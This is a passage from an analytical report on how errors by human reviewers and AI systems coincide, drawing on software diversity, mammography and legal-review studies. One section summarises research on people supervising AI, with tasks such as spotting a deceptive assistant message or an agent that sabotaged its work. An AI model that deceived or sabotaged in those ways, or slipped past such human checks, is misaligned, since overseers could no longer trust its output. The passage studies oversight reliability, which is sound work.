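Some offices use panels that decide by majority. Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding versions to a vote can make it less reliable if more than half of the population of versions fails on some inputs. Hard filings meet this condition, because unassisted reviewers miss 55% of them. A single unassisted reviewer misses 50 of the 500 defects. A panel of three misses 32 and a panel of five about 30, because the vote removes nearly all the misses on ordinary filings. Beyond five reviewers the number rises again towards 50, because a larger panel is more likely to wrongly clear the hard filings.

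Letting any reviewer stop a filing avoids this problem because each extra reviewer has some chance of catching a hard filing. Every reviewer also adds false alarms.

### How a shared instruction makes a case hard for everyone

In the model, difficulty depends on how a team works as well as on the case, so changing the process changes the difficulty function. Two teams that follow the same instruction share any difficulty it creates.

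Suppose the office's manual gives an outdated time limit for one type of debt, and 10 of the 500 defective filings are too late under the current law but in time according to the manual. Reviewers in both tracks who follow the manual will clear all 10. If the miss rates for the other 490 are unchanged, the assisted track's overall miss rate rises from 5% to 6.9% and the unassisted track's from 10% to 11.8%. The joint miss rate rises from 1.85% to 3.8%, so about 19 defective filings pass both tracks. Multiplying the tracks' new miss rates would predict about 4 such filings.

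Both tracks have a 100% chance of missing those 10 filings, so keeping the tracks in separate buildings or hiding the AI output from the unassisted reviewers would not help. The reviewers can still be conditionally independent, because neither track's verdict influences the other's.

Software experiments have produced the same kind of error. Bishop reports that flaws in the shared specification were the main cause of the common faults in the early experiments, mostly because the specification was incomplete or ambiguous. In an experiment on a reactor shut-down program, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification, but so did 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. An office that checks its reviewers against its own manual can expect something similar, since the check will find lapses of attention but not errors in the manual.

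An ambiguous instruction can do less harm than a wrong one because people may resolve the ambiguity differently. In the Project on Diverse Software, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a reactor protection system. Bishop reports that every fault found by testing the programs against each other came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults occurred in only one program, and two occurred in two programs.

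Communication can remove some shared errors. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that correcting a specification removes a likely cause of faults in several versions at once. But a correction that answers one team's question can spread that team's view of the problem to the others. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 partly because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations in which engineers catch errors in the requirements. Similarly, when an unassisted reviewer questions the manual, a review office must choose whether to send the answer to both tracks, which may correct a shared mistake or introduce one.

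### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that the reviewers do not influence each other. If they do, it needs another term, the average covariance between the two verdicts on the same filing. For example, if contact between the tracks raised the chance that both miss a hard filing from 17.6% to 25% without changing either track's own miss rate, another 3.7 defective filings would pass. Each track's average miss rates for hard and ordinary filings would not show this, because they do not measure how often both tracks miss the same filing.

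Salako and Strigini argue that perfect separation is unlikely in software development, since programmers often share an education and use the same reference books. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, wrote the covariance formula for a reader of breast X-rays and a computer aid, but doubted that readers who see the aid's marks remain conditionally independent of it. Influence between reviewers can also help. A second reviewer who knows that the first skipped the annexes can read them more carefully, and Salako and Strigini show that deliberately created negative dependence can improve a system's expected reliability.

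Sorting filings into two types also hides variation within each type. Suppose unassisted reviewers miss 90% of one half of the hard filings and 20% of the other, while assisted reviewers miss 60% and 4%. The averages are still 55% and 32%, but joint misses rise from about 9 to about 14. Littlewood and colleagues expect versions to fail together more often than independence predicts even within a class of similar inputs. They suggest that a regulator treat the figure calculated from classes as a limit on the reliability anyone can claim. The hypothetical office would therefore claim no fewer than about 9 joint misses unless it had evidence of negative covariance within the types.

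The model describes averages over everyone who might review a case, and a particular pair of reviewers can differ greatly from the average. This is a serious limitation for software, because a company installs two specific programs and runs them for years. The model fits better when each track has many members, because each filing goes to a new pair and the differences between pairs even out over the docket. If each track has only one or two reviewers, their habits matter more than the average for the profession.

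The difficulty function also requires a right answer for every case. Littlewood and colleagues note that deciding whether a program has failed typically requires a specification that covers every possible input. If both tracks clear 10 filings on a reasonable reading of a rule, and the office scores them against a senior lawyer's stricter reading, the office records 10 additional joint misses. The covariance is then calculated the same way as for the outdated manual, even though the tracks shared a reasonable interpretation rather than a mistake.

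## Which mistakes unaided people and AI systems share

An assisted reviewer's errors come partly from the reviewer and partly from the AI system, so it helps to know first how often people and AI systems make mistakes on the same cases when neither has seen the other's answer. Any overlap then comes from the cases themselves or from shared training and habits.

### Fake photographs as evidence

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, gave people and AI models the same task. They collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. An OpenAI model described each photograph, and six image generators each made a fake from every description, for a total of 1,200 fakes. Each of 136 volunteers without forensic training judged ten genuine images and ten fakes. Four AI models judged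 all 1,400 images: GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded, and Qwen3-VL-235B.

The volunteers were right 64.8% of the time. They missed 34.6% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs. None of the models rejected a genuine photograph, but they missed between 42% and 68% of the fakes.

Tan and colleagues recorded whether each judge was right on each of 999 images and correlated these records. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.34 between the volunteers and any one model, and 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with about 9.9% expected if their errors were independent.

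The volunteers and the models were both wrong on 15.2% of images. Only the models were wrong on another 18.8%, and only the volunteers on 10.4%, so the models were wrong on 34% in total and the volunteers on 25.6%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 8.7% of images. The observed figure is about 1.7 times as high, so the researchers understate the overlap when they call human and model errors "largely uncorrelated".

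The fakes that fooled people were mostly the ones that fooled the models, as the detection rates for each generator show.

| Image generator | Fakes that volunteers caught | Fakes that the average model caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
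| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates of a volunteer and a typical model gives an estimate that both would miss 19.5% of the fakes. Multiplying the rates separately for each generator and averaging the results, as the covariance formula requires, gives about 25.5%. The second estimate is higher because better generators make fakes harder for both people and models to detect.

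The type of object in the photograph had less consistent effects. The volunteers did worst on receipts, rejecting half of the genuine ones, often because of creases and warped paper. Gemini 3 Flash judged 90% of the receipt images correctly. Other images fooled only the models. All four models accepted a fake photograph of burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes, but one volunteer rejected it, saying nobody would serve burnt food that way.

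The low correlation between people and models partly reflects how few people saw each image. Each fake received fewer than two human judgements on average, and one person's lapse of attention lowers the correlation with any other judge. The models ran with almost no randomness, so such lapses did not lower the correlations between them. For an office, though, human lapses are less dangerous than shared blind spots, because one reviewer's random slip seldom coincides with a miss by the other track.

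The models also all seemed to require strong evidence before calling an image fake, which made them miss the same fakes. When Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with the model's stated confidence, three of the four models separated fakes from genuine photographs more reliably than the volunteers did. A lower threshold might therefore have caught some of the fakes that all four accepted, while also causing some false alarms. The volunteers were not court staff, and the researchers had told them that some images were fake, so trained reviewers working with a full case file could share more or fewer mistakes with AI.

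### How often AI systems share errors with each other

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and of 349 models to about 12,000 questions on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On Helm this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

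This measure suggests that models often go wrong for a common reason, since unrelated mistakes would be spread more evenly over the wrong options. It does not show how often two models are wrong on the same question, which is what matters for a yes/no verdict.

Models from the same developer agreed more on wrong answers, as did models of similar size. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and size. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 percentage points more agreement, compared with 2.2 for a shared developer. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, compared with 1.4 for accuracy. An office that buys two leading systems from different vendors may therefore find that they share more mistakes than it expected.

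Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a model judge overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

Agreement was stronger still on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, without internet access, on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had checked. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

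The average model answered about 75% of the questions correctly. If the models' errors had been independent, all 15 would have been right on about three questions, and a majority vote would have scored about 98%. Instead, all 15 were right on 95 questions, and the vote scored 84.3%. That was better than the average model but worse than each of the best four, and well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote does not show which model to trust. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no way of combining the answers would recover this knowledge without a separate source of truth, although they report results only for a majority vote.

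Some of the hardest questions were unfair tests of the models. Two referred to a government resolution that the researchers had not supplied, and one depended on a court ruling issued after the models were trained. Another had an option that mistakenly read "thirty percent (10%)". A lawyer with the resolution and the ruling could have answered the first three. Errors that AI systems make because they lack a document are among those an unassisted reviewer is best placed to catch, if the reviewer has it.

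The extent to which models share errors varies across other tasks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors correlated at 0.83 on average, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models of the same family were not clearly more alike than others. In a document-classification task in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), two models both misclassified 52% of the documents that at least one of them got wrong.

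*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 forecasting questions. It compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Models can also disagree with each other more than people do. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) compared how models and trained coders labeled descriptions of rituals. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), averaged 0.23 between models and 0.57 between human coders. The researchers attribute this to different readings of ambiguous descriptions. Using several models for such a task would add variety, but mostly because the models are unreliable.

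### Cancers that two radiologists missed

Breast screening gives the best view of what AI adds to a pair of human reviewers, because in many countries two people routinely read each mammogram, and later diagnoses reveal many of the cancers they missed. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 women and compared its verdicts with the original readings and with diagnoses in the 39 months after screening. Five British services had screened most of the women in 2015 and 2016. Several of the researchers work at Google.

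The women had 2,001 cancers in all. The services found 876 at the original screening, and the other 1,125 were found later, either between screenings or at the next one. The AI system flagged 91.3% of the first group but only about 25% of the second. The following table converts these percentages into numbers of women.

| | AI flagged | AI did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 800 | 76 | 876 |
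| Found later | 282 | 843 | 1,125 |
| Total | 1,082 | 919 | 2,001 |

The services and the AI system missed about 843 of the same cancers, compared with about 517 if their misses had been independent (phi was about 0.66). Much of this overlap has little to do with how people or machines read images, because some of the later cancers were too small to see at the original screening or had not yet formed.

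Kelly and colleagues also simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI system. Before arbitration, in which a panel reviews disputed cases, the first reader and the AI system together flagged 231 cancers that both human readers missed, and missed 40 that the human pair flagged. Judging by the detection rates, both pairings found roughly 950 others.

Most of that overlap is unavoidable, because the first reader belongs to both pairs and any cancer the first reader flagged counts for both. The 231 and the 40 are more informative because they show what each alternative second reader adds. The AI system added far more, partly because it flagged 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the first reader. The simulation also increased arbitration readings by 60%, and it does not show how many of the extra cancers the panel would have recognised.

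The human pairs were not fully independent, because at four of the five services the second reader could see the first reader's opinion. A second reader who could not see it might have found a few more of the 231 cancers.

Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, studied 729 Australian women whose cancers were found at screening after two radiologists had read their previous mammograms as normal. Experienced radiologists re-examined the earlier images and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible and missed. Two publicly available AI models, which the team had adapted to Australian images, detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the others.

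It is unclear from the paper whether the models scored the earlier images, on which two radiologists had missed the cancers, or the later ones, on which screening had found them. If they scored the earlier images, finding 80% of these cancers would make AI a valuable third reader. If they scored the later ones, the 80% does not measure how many missed cancers AI would have caught, but the gap between the two groups would still suggest that the cancers radiologists overlook are also harder for AI.

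Some cancers are harder for AI systems to detect than for people, and others are harder for people. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined 26 cancers on which a commercial AI system and at least one human reader disagreed. The 15 that the AI system missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, and the 11 that people missed had a median size of 21 millimetres. The researchers suggest that people tended to overlook larger areas or judge them harmless, while the AI system scored the cancers it missed below its threshold for suspicion, sometimes only narrowly. The sample is small, and 10 of the 11 cancers that people missed came from one hospital's data. It also includes no cancers that both the AI system and all the human readers missed.

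### Why people and AI miss the same cases

Some cases contain little evidence of the defect, and people and AI systems that have only that evidence will often miss it. In the ethnographic study, models did better on features that human coders agreed on more (a correlation of 0.61). Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern in mammograms, where their models were more accurate on cancers that two radiologists marked in nearly the same place.

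*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) separates difficulty from other causes of shared error, though only among AI models. Three copies of the same model each judged the same teammate in a group of AI agents. For the Claude models tested, all three copies were wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. A statistical model that used only how hard each teammate was to judge and how accurate each AI model was predicted 3.8 to 11.2 times. Replacing some copies with different models removes only the shared error above that prediction. If the same holds for people and AI, most of their shared error would remain however different the two kinds of reviewer are, but nobody has yet tested this.

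Training can add to the mistakes that people and AI systems share. Many AI systems learn from cases that people have labelled, and if those people made the same mistake on most cases of some kind, the system learns the mistake as the right answer. A system trained on the Los Angeles court's past decisions, for instance, would learn from defective requests labelled as sound because the court granted them. Training on later outcomes avoids part of the problem, but only when someone discovers the outcome, so a patient whose cancer is never diagnosed would still be recorded as healthy.

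People and AI systems may also follow the same conventions. If an office also puts its staff manual in the AI system's prompt, a mistake in the manual, such as the outdated time limit in the earlier example, will mislead both. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two annotators and the model GPT-5.6 Sol used the same list of 17 kinds of error to check AI agents' work. The model agreed with the annotators on 88.0% of judgements, about as often as they agreed with each other (86.8%), and the difference was well within the margin of error. Without a known right answer, the figures cannot show how often the model and the annotators agreed because they were right and how often because they made the same mistake.

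### Whether better AI shares more of people's errors

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models have more similar errors, but their finding applies to pairs of models and does not settle whether AI systems will also come to err more like people. Even if the errors of people and AI systems became more correlated, the two would not necessarily miss more of the same filings, since a system that misses few filings can have few misses in common with people. As its AI system improves, an office can expect the remaining misses to be less varied, because errors on ordinary filings are usually fixed first.

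Jiang and colleagues' figures fit this expectation. Before they adapted the better of their two models to local images, it missed 31.5% of the cancers that radiologists had overlooked and 18% to 22% of the others. Afterwards it missed about 17% of the overlooked cancers and 10% to 11% of the others. The gap in percentage points shrank, but the model was still about one and a half times as likely to miss the overlooked cancers as the others.

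Training on human verdicts could have a worse effect. In the hypothetical office, unassisted reviewers miss 5% of the 450 ordinary defective filings and 55% of the 50 hard ones. Suppose an AI system trained on their verdicts always gives the verdict most of them would give. It will catch every ordinary defect, because most reviewers catch them, and clear all 50 hard filings, because most reviewers clear them. It will miss 50 defects in total, the same number as the average reviewer.

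An unassisted reviewer would miss 27.5 of the same 50 filings, but two unassisted reviewers working separately would share only about 16 misses. If their errors were independent, they would share 5. The system shares more errors with a reviewer than another reviewer does because it has learned the reviewers' common weakness but not their individual lapses, which a second person can catch. Further training on the same verdicts would not help, since the system already reproduces them perfectly. It would need examples in which someone had established the right answer by other means, such as an audit of filings that reviewers had cleared.

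## How AI advice changes the errors a reviewer makes

An assisted reviewer may correct the AI system's mistakes, adopt them or overrule good advice, so the errors that people and AI systems make separately are only a starting point for predicting the errors they make together. In 2003 Strigini and colleagues described these possibilities by treating a radiologist and a computer aid as one system with two parts, either of which can fail.

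The researchers studied breast screening. The aid searched a digitised X-ray for suspicious features and marked them with prompts, and a trained reader then decided whether to call the woman back for tests. The aid did not recommend a verdict, and users received firm instructions not to treat it as a diagnostic tool. The researchers modelled only misses, where the reader does not recall a woman who has cancer.

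### Two models of a reader with a computer aid

The parallel detection model follows the aid's intended use. The reader searches the films alone, then looks at the prompts and examines every prompted feature as carefully as the ones already noticed. A cancer escapes notice only if the reader and the aid both overlook it, and judging what has been noticed depends on the reader alone:

P(miss) = P(both overlook the cancer) + P(at least one notices it, but the reader misjudges it)

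Faint cancers tend to escape both, so the first term includes the covariance of the two difficulty functions, as for two review tracks.

Strigini and colleagues doubted that real readers work this way. A trial can hardly measure the failure rates for noticing and judging separately, because nobody can observe when one ends and the other begins. Readers may also judge a feature differently when the aid has pointed it out, or search less carefully because they expect prompts.

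They therefore proposed a sequential model, which allows the aid to influence the reader in any way at all. It needs only the reader's miss rate on cancers that the aid prompted and on cancers that it missed (the vertical bar means "given that"):

P(miss) = P(miss | aid right) × P(aid right) + P(miss | aid wrong) × P(aid wrong)

The difference between the two miss rates, P(miss | aid wrong) minus P(miss | aid right), is the coherence index. It is 1 for a reader who is right exactly when the aid is right, as someone who copied it would be. It is 0 when the aid's success or failure makes no difference to the reader's. With t for the index, the formula becomes

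P(miss) = P(miss | aid right) + t × P(aid wrong)

A better aid can reduce only the second term. The reader's miss rate when the aid is right sets a floor that only a change in the reader can lower.

The index does not measure how much the aid helps. Readers who distrust and ignore the aid have an index of 0, but the prompts may still distract them and make them perform worse than they would without it. A reader who receives a wrong prompt may also perform differently from one who receives no prompts.

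### Improving the aid tenfold

Strigini and colleagues illustrated the model with invented figures of a realistic size.

| Type of cancer | Share in screening | Aid misses | Reader misses if aid is wrong | Reader misses if aid is right | Coherence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% | 0.04 |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% | 0.50 |

A reader using the aid misses a cancer with probability 0.189. Making the aid ten times less likely to miss easy cancers would lower this only to 0.187, because readers find most easy cancers whatever the aid does. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 0.171, although only a tenth of cancers are difficult. Even a perfect aid would lower it only to 0.166.

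The choice of test cases also affects how useful an aid looks, and trials often contain more difficult cases than ordinary work does. If 20% of cancers were difficult instead of 10%, the improvement on difficult cancers would cut the miss rate by 3.7 percentage points, about twice the gain in ordinary screening.

Averages over all cancers understate how much the aid's mistakes raise the miss rate. The aid misses 10.4% of cancers and the average coherence index is 0.086, and multiplying the two gives an estimated increase of 0.9 percentage points. The actual increase is 2.3 points, because the aid fails most often on the cancers for which readers depend on it most.

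Strigini and colleagues also warn that a high index may not mean the aid influenced the reader. If an analyst ignored the difference between easy and difficult cancers in this example, the reader would appear to miss 46% of cancers when the aid is wrong and 16% when it is right, giving an index of about 0.31. Much of that would arise because both the reader and the aid are more likely to miss difficult cancers, which would happen even if the reader never looked at the prompts.

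### Readers who saw wrong prompts

To use the model, the group needed to know how often readers miss a cancer that the aid has missed. In a British trial, 50 readers had judged 180 sets of mammograms twice, once with an aid called R2 ImageChecker and once without. The aid made no significant difference to their average accuracy. It missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, which was too few for the group's purpose.

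Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. Thirty had cancer, and the aid had missed 20 of them. Twenty readers from an earlier trial judged the cases with the aid's prompts. They did so badly that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the prompts.

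| What the aid did | Cancers | Recalled by readers with the aid | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Prompted only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Placed no prompts | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

All 20 readers with the aid cleared the same two cancers. Six of the unaided readers recalled one of these, and four recalled the other. Senior readers later judged that six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. When those six were left out, readers still recalled fewer of the cancers with the aid (61%) than without it (73%).

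The readers with the aid also did nine points worse on cancers that it had prompted correctly, where no wrong prompt could have misled them. That gap may be due to chance, or the groups may have differed, since the researchers could not assign readers at random. If the groups differed by nine points on every kind of cancer, the missing prompts would account for about 16 points of the 25-point gap on cancers the aid did not prompt.

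The coherence index needs a similar correction. Readers with the aid missed about 61% of the cancers it had missed and 19% of those it had prompted, an index of 0.42. Unaided readers, who never saw the prompts, missed 43% and 10% of the same two groups, an index of 0.33. Most of the index therefore reflects the difficulty of the cases. An office measuring how far its reviewers follow an AI system needs unassisted verdicts on the same files to make this correction.

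Alberdi and colleagues suggest that some readers searched less carefully when they saw no prompts. Others may have noticed an abnormality but judged it harmless because it had no prompt. That could be sensible, because the aid placed prompts on most healthy women's films and a film without any was more likely to be normal. Readers with the aid recalled slightly fewer healthy women, although the difference was not significant.

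The test was unlike real screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer. The readers had learned in the earlier trial that the aid missed relatively few cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds. Of the only ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful. The readers had been told to study the films in the usual way while paying particular attention to the prompts, but this instruction alone did not keep their judgement separate from the aid's.

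### Weaker and stronger readers

The group later reanalysed the British trial, in which every reader had judged every case both with and without the aid. An average effect near zero could hide gains for some readers and losses for others. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) estimated how the aid changed the chance of recall at each combination of cancer difficulty and reader ability. They measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of unaided readers who missed it, and a reader's ability by the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled, also without the aid.

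With the aid, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the six strongest readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7). Without the aid, the strongest readers had recalled 40% of the difficult cancers and the weaker readers 29%, so the strongest readers' loss was larger than their lead over the weaker readers. The strongest readers also recalled 12 points fewer of the cancers that routine screening had missed.

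The finding about the six strongest readers rests on about 90 readings, and the researchers set the boundaries between groups after seeing the results. They also chose the six by their unaided scores, some of which were probably raised by luck and would have been lower on a second reading anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little effect, because readers' ability scores were not significantly correlated with how many cancers they found.

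The data also do not show that wrong prompts caused the loss. When the researchers separately analyzed the cancers the aid prompted correctly and those it did not, they found no significant effect on the strongest readers in either group.

The aid also did worst on the cancers that readers found hardest, prompting only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones. A review office could have the same problem if most of the defects its AI system misses are in hard filings, because the reviewers best able to find those defects would then lose the most accuracy by following it.

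### People supervising AI with AI advice

Computer aids of the early 2000s only marked places to look, but a language model can give an answer and argue for it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested people on tasks that arise in supervising AI systems, such as deciding whether a household robot should carry out a request, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and whether an AI agent had sabotaged its task. Other items tested reasoning or factual knowledge. They collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from 416 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants.

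The researchers chose tasks on which an AI model scored below 70%, so both people and models would often be wrong. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. One group received no advice. A second saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale. A third worked through smaller questions that Gemini had split the task into, many of which it had already answered. For comparison, the team recorded whether Sonnet and Gemini answered each item correctly on their own.

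| Human accuracy, without and with advice | Sonnet's candidate answers | Gemini's smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% and 61.7% | 62.5% and 64.5% |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% and 20.6% | 36.2% and 21.8% |
| Items the model got right | about 76% and 84% | about 78% and 89% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Sonnet's advice raised human accuracy by about 7 points on the 65% of items where Sonnet was right, and accuracy fell by 16 points on the 35% where it was wrong. The coherence index rose from about 0.40 without advice to 0.63 with Sonnet's advice, and from 0.41 to 0.67 with Gemini's. The starting value of about 0.40 again reflects items that were hard for both the reviewers and the model, while the increase may come from the advice.

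Without advice, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. With Sonnet's advice, this fell to about 7%. The share of items that both got wrong rose from 22% to about 28%, whereas independent errors would have given about 13% in each case. Excess joint error, the difference between the observed rate and the rate under independence, therefore grew from 9 to about 14 percentage points, although human accuracy hardly changed.

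The robot tasks come closest to a review of filings, because approving a dangerous plan is a miss. On the detailed plans, people without advice recognised 89.7% of the unsafe ones, compared with 81.2% for people advised by Sonnet and 84.9% for those advised by Gemini. People with advice were better at approving safe plans. Advice therefore increased misses and reduced false alarms, as the prompts seem to have done in the mammography experiment. Following Sonnet's advice could add many misses because people working alone caught far more unsafe requests than Sonnet did. On tasks that named the objects and actions involved, people refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

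Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational. They collected data for the conditions in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the people who received advice may have differed from the others in ways that affected their answers. Some groups were also small. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without advice, so one or two careless or careful raters could have changed that result considerably. The team also used each method with only one model, so it cannot tell whether the method or the model caused the difference in results.

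A general difference in skill or effort would not easily explain the main pattern, though. Less careful people would have done worse on all items, but people with advice did worse only where the model was wrong and better where it was right. This happened with both kinds of advice. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

The measure is imperfect because it uses the answers each model gave on its own, not the advice that people saw, so a person could see the right answer on an item that Sonnet had got wrong. On the factual and cultural questions, the models could search the web when working alone but not when giving advice. With advice from Sonnet, accuracy on the factual questions fell by 26 points, so some of the harm came from advice that was worse than the model's own answers.

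### When reviewers catch the AI's mistakes

The outcome was better in a study of default judgments, where law students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. Worledge and colleagues, who ran it, assigned participants to groups at random, unlike Shi and colleagues, which makes the comparison more trustworthy.

The assisted students also missed fewer defects. The published detection rates imply that they missed 14 of the 89 defects across the seven legal requirements, while students without the assistant missed 22. Most of the improvement came from the requirement that the amount requested match the complaint, where misses fell from seven to one. On the debtor's address, assisted students missed seven defects and unassisted students missed six. On the chain of ownership of the debt, both groups missed three of six.

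Students using the assistant were wrong on about 6% of requirements, compared with 7% for the assistant alone and 12% for students without it. They corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but still made almost as many errors as it did, so they must have overruled several dozen correct recommendations. Their errors were therefore less like the assistant's than the similar accuracy suggests, which helps a second check find them.

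Several features of the task made the assistant's mistakes easier to catch. Each verdict covered a single requirement and came with citations, so a student could open the cited page and compare. Checking whether a date or an amount matches the file is a narrower task than judging whether a message is deceptive. The students also had 80 minutes of training and more time per case than court staff have. The assistant was wrong on about 7% of requirements, compared with 35% of items for Sonnet. Worledge and colleagues note that months of use might make people rely on the assistant too much or too little, which a four-hour session could not test.

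### How the display affects reliance

The difference between the two studies suggests that what reviewers see matters as well as how accurate the AI system is. Shi and colleagues, whose project Rishub Jain led, cite a fact-checking study by Jain and others. Participants relied on the AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence without its verdict. Showing the verdict led them to accept more wrong answers.

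Explanations do not always help people spot mistakes. Shi and colleagues cite research by Gagan Bansal and others in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation even when it was wrong. Worledge and colleagues chose citations because earlier studies had found that free-form explanations increase over-reliance, while evidence that people can check reduces it. But their assistant also showed its verdict and an explanation, and they did not test citations without them.

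Shi and colleagues tried to limit deference by showing Sonnet's candidate answers in random order and hiding its confidence. Even so, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception tasks and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. Picking at random between two answers would have been right half the time. People could not see the ranking, so either the rationale for the wrong answer was more persuasive or the item misled people and Sonnet in the same way.

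Dividing a task into smaller questions can also leave people with little to decide. On one set of cultural questions, Gemini had already answered 96% of the smaller questions, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none open. People mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own. An earlier study by Yuzheng Xu and others found that when this method was used to detect deception, the smaller questions asked what a conversation was about and no longer asked whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. A legal checklist written by an AI system could fail in the same way by omitting the requirement that a filing breaches.

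Asking reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see the advice might preserve more of their corrections. Shi and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. Early commitment would make the parallel detection model more realistic, but only if reviewers do not change correct first judgements to match the advice. An office could check this by recording the first and final judgements.

### From weighing advice to copying it

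In the hypothetical office, assisted reviewers miss 2% of the 450 ordinary defective filings and 32% of the 50 hard ones. Suppose the AI system alone misses 5% of the ordinary filings and 40% of the hard ones, or 42.5 defects in all. On ordinary filings, the reviewers miss 21% of the defects that the system missed and 1% of those it flagged. On hard filings, they miss 65% of the defects that the system missed and 10% of those it flagged. Together, these rates give the assisted track's 25 misses, about 18 of which the AI system also missed.

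The table compares these reviewers with others who ignore the advice, and so perform like unassisted reviewers, and with others who copy it. It assumes that unassisted reviewers and the AI system err independently on filings of the same type.

| How assisted reviewers use the advice | Defects an assisted reviewer misses | Of these, missed by the AI system too | Also missed by an unassisted reviewer | Also missed by a second assisted reviewer |
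|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 50 | 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Weigh it | 25 | 18 | 9 | 10 |
| Copy it | 42.5 | 42.5 | 12 | 42.5 |

Reviewers who weigh the advice do best individually, but adding a second assisted reviewer helps less than the earlier best case of 5 shared misses suggested. Two assisted reviewers who see the same recommendation share about 10 misses, because each is likely to miss a hard defect that the system overlooks. An unassisted reviewer misses twice as many defects as an assisted one, but gives slightly better protection as the second reviewer.

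The more closely assisted reviewers copy the AI system, the more their errors match its errors. If they copy it completely, a second assisted reviewer catches none of the 42.5 defects that the assisted track misses, while an unassisted reviewer still catches about 30. About 12 defects get past both tracks, and that number depends entirely on how often unassisted people and the AI system overlook the same defects.

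## When an unassisted track stops being independent

An unassisted reviewer protects against an AI system's mistakes only if the verdict comes from the reviewer's own reading of the file. Hiding the AI output on each case does not guarantee this. Reviewers may have learned the work from cases that AI labelled, or may use AI on other days. Some may consult a chatbot without telling anyone. Both tracks may rely on a summary or reference table that an AI system produced.

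### Learning from AI-labelled cases

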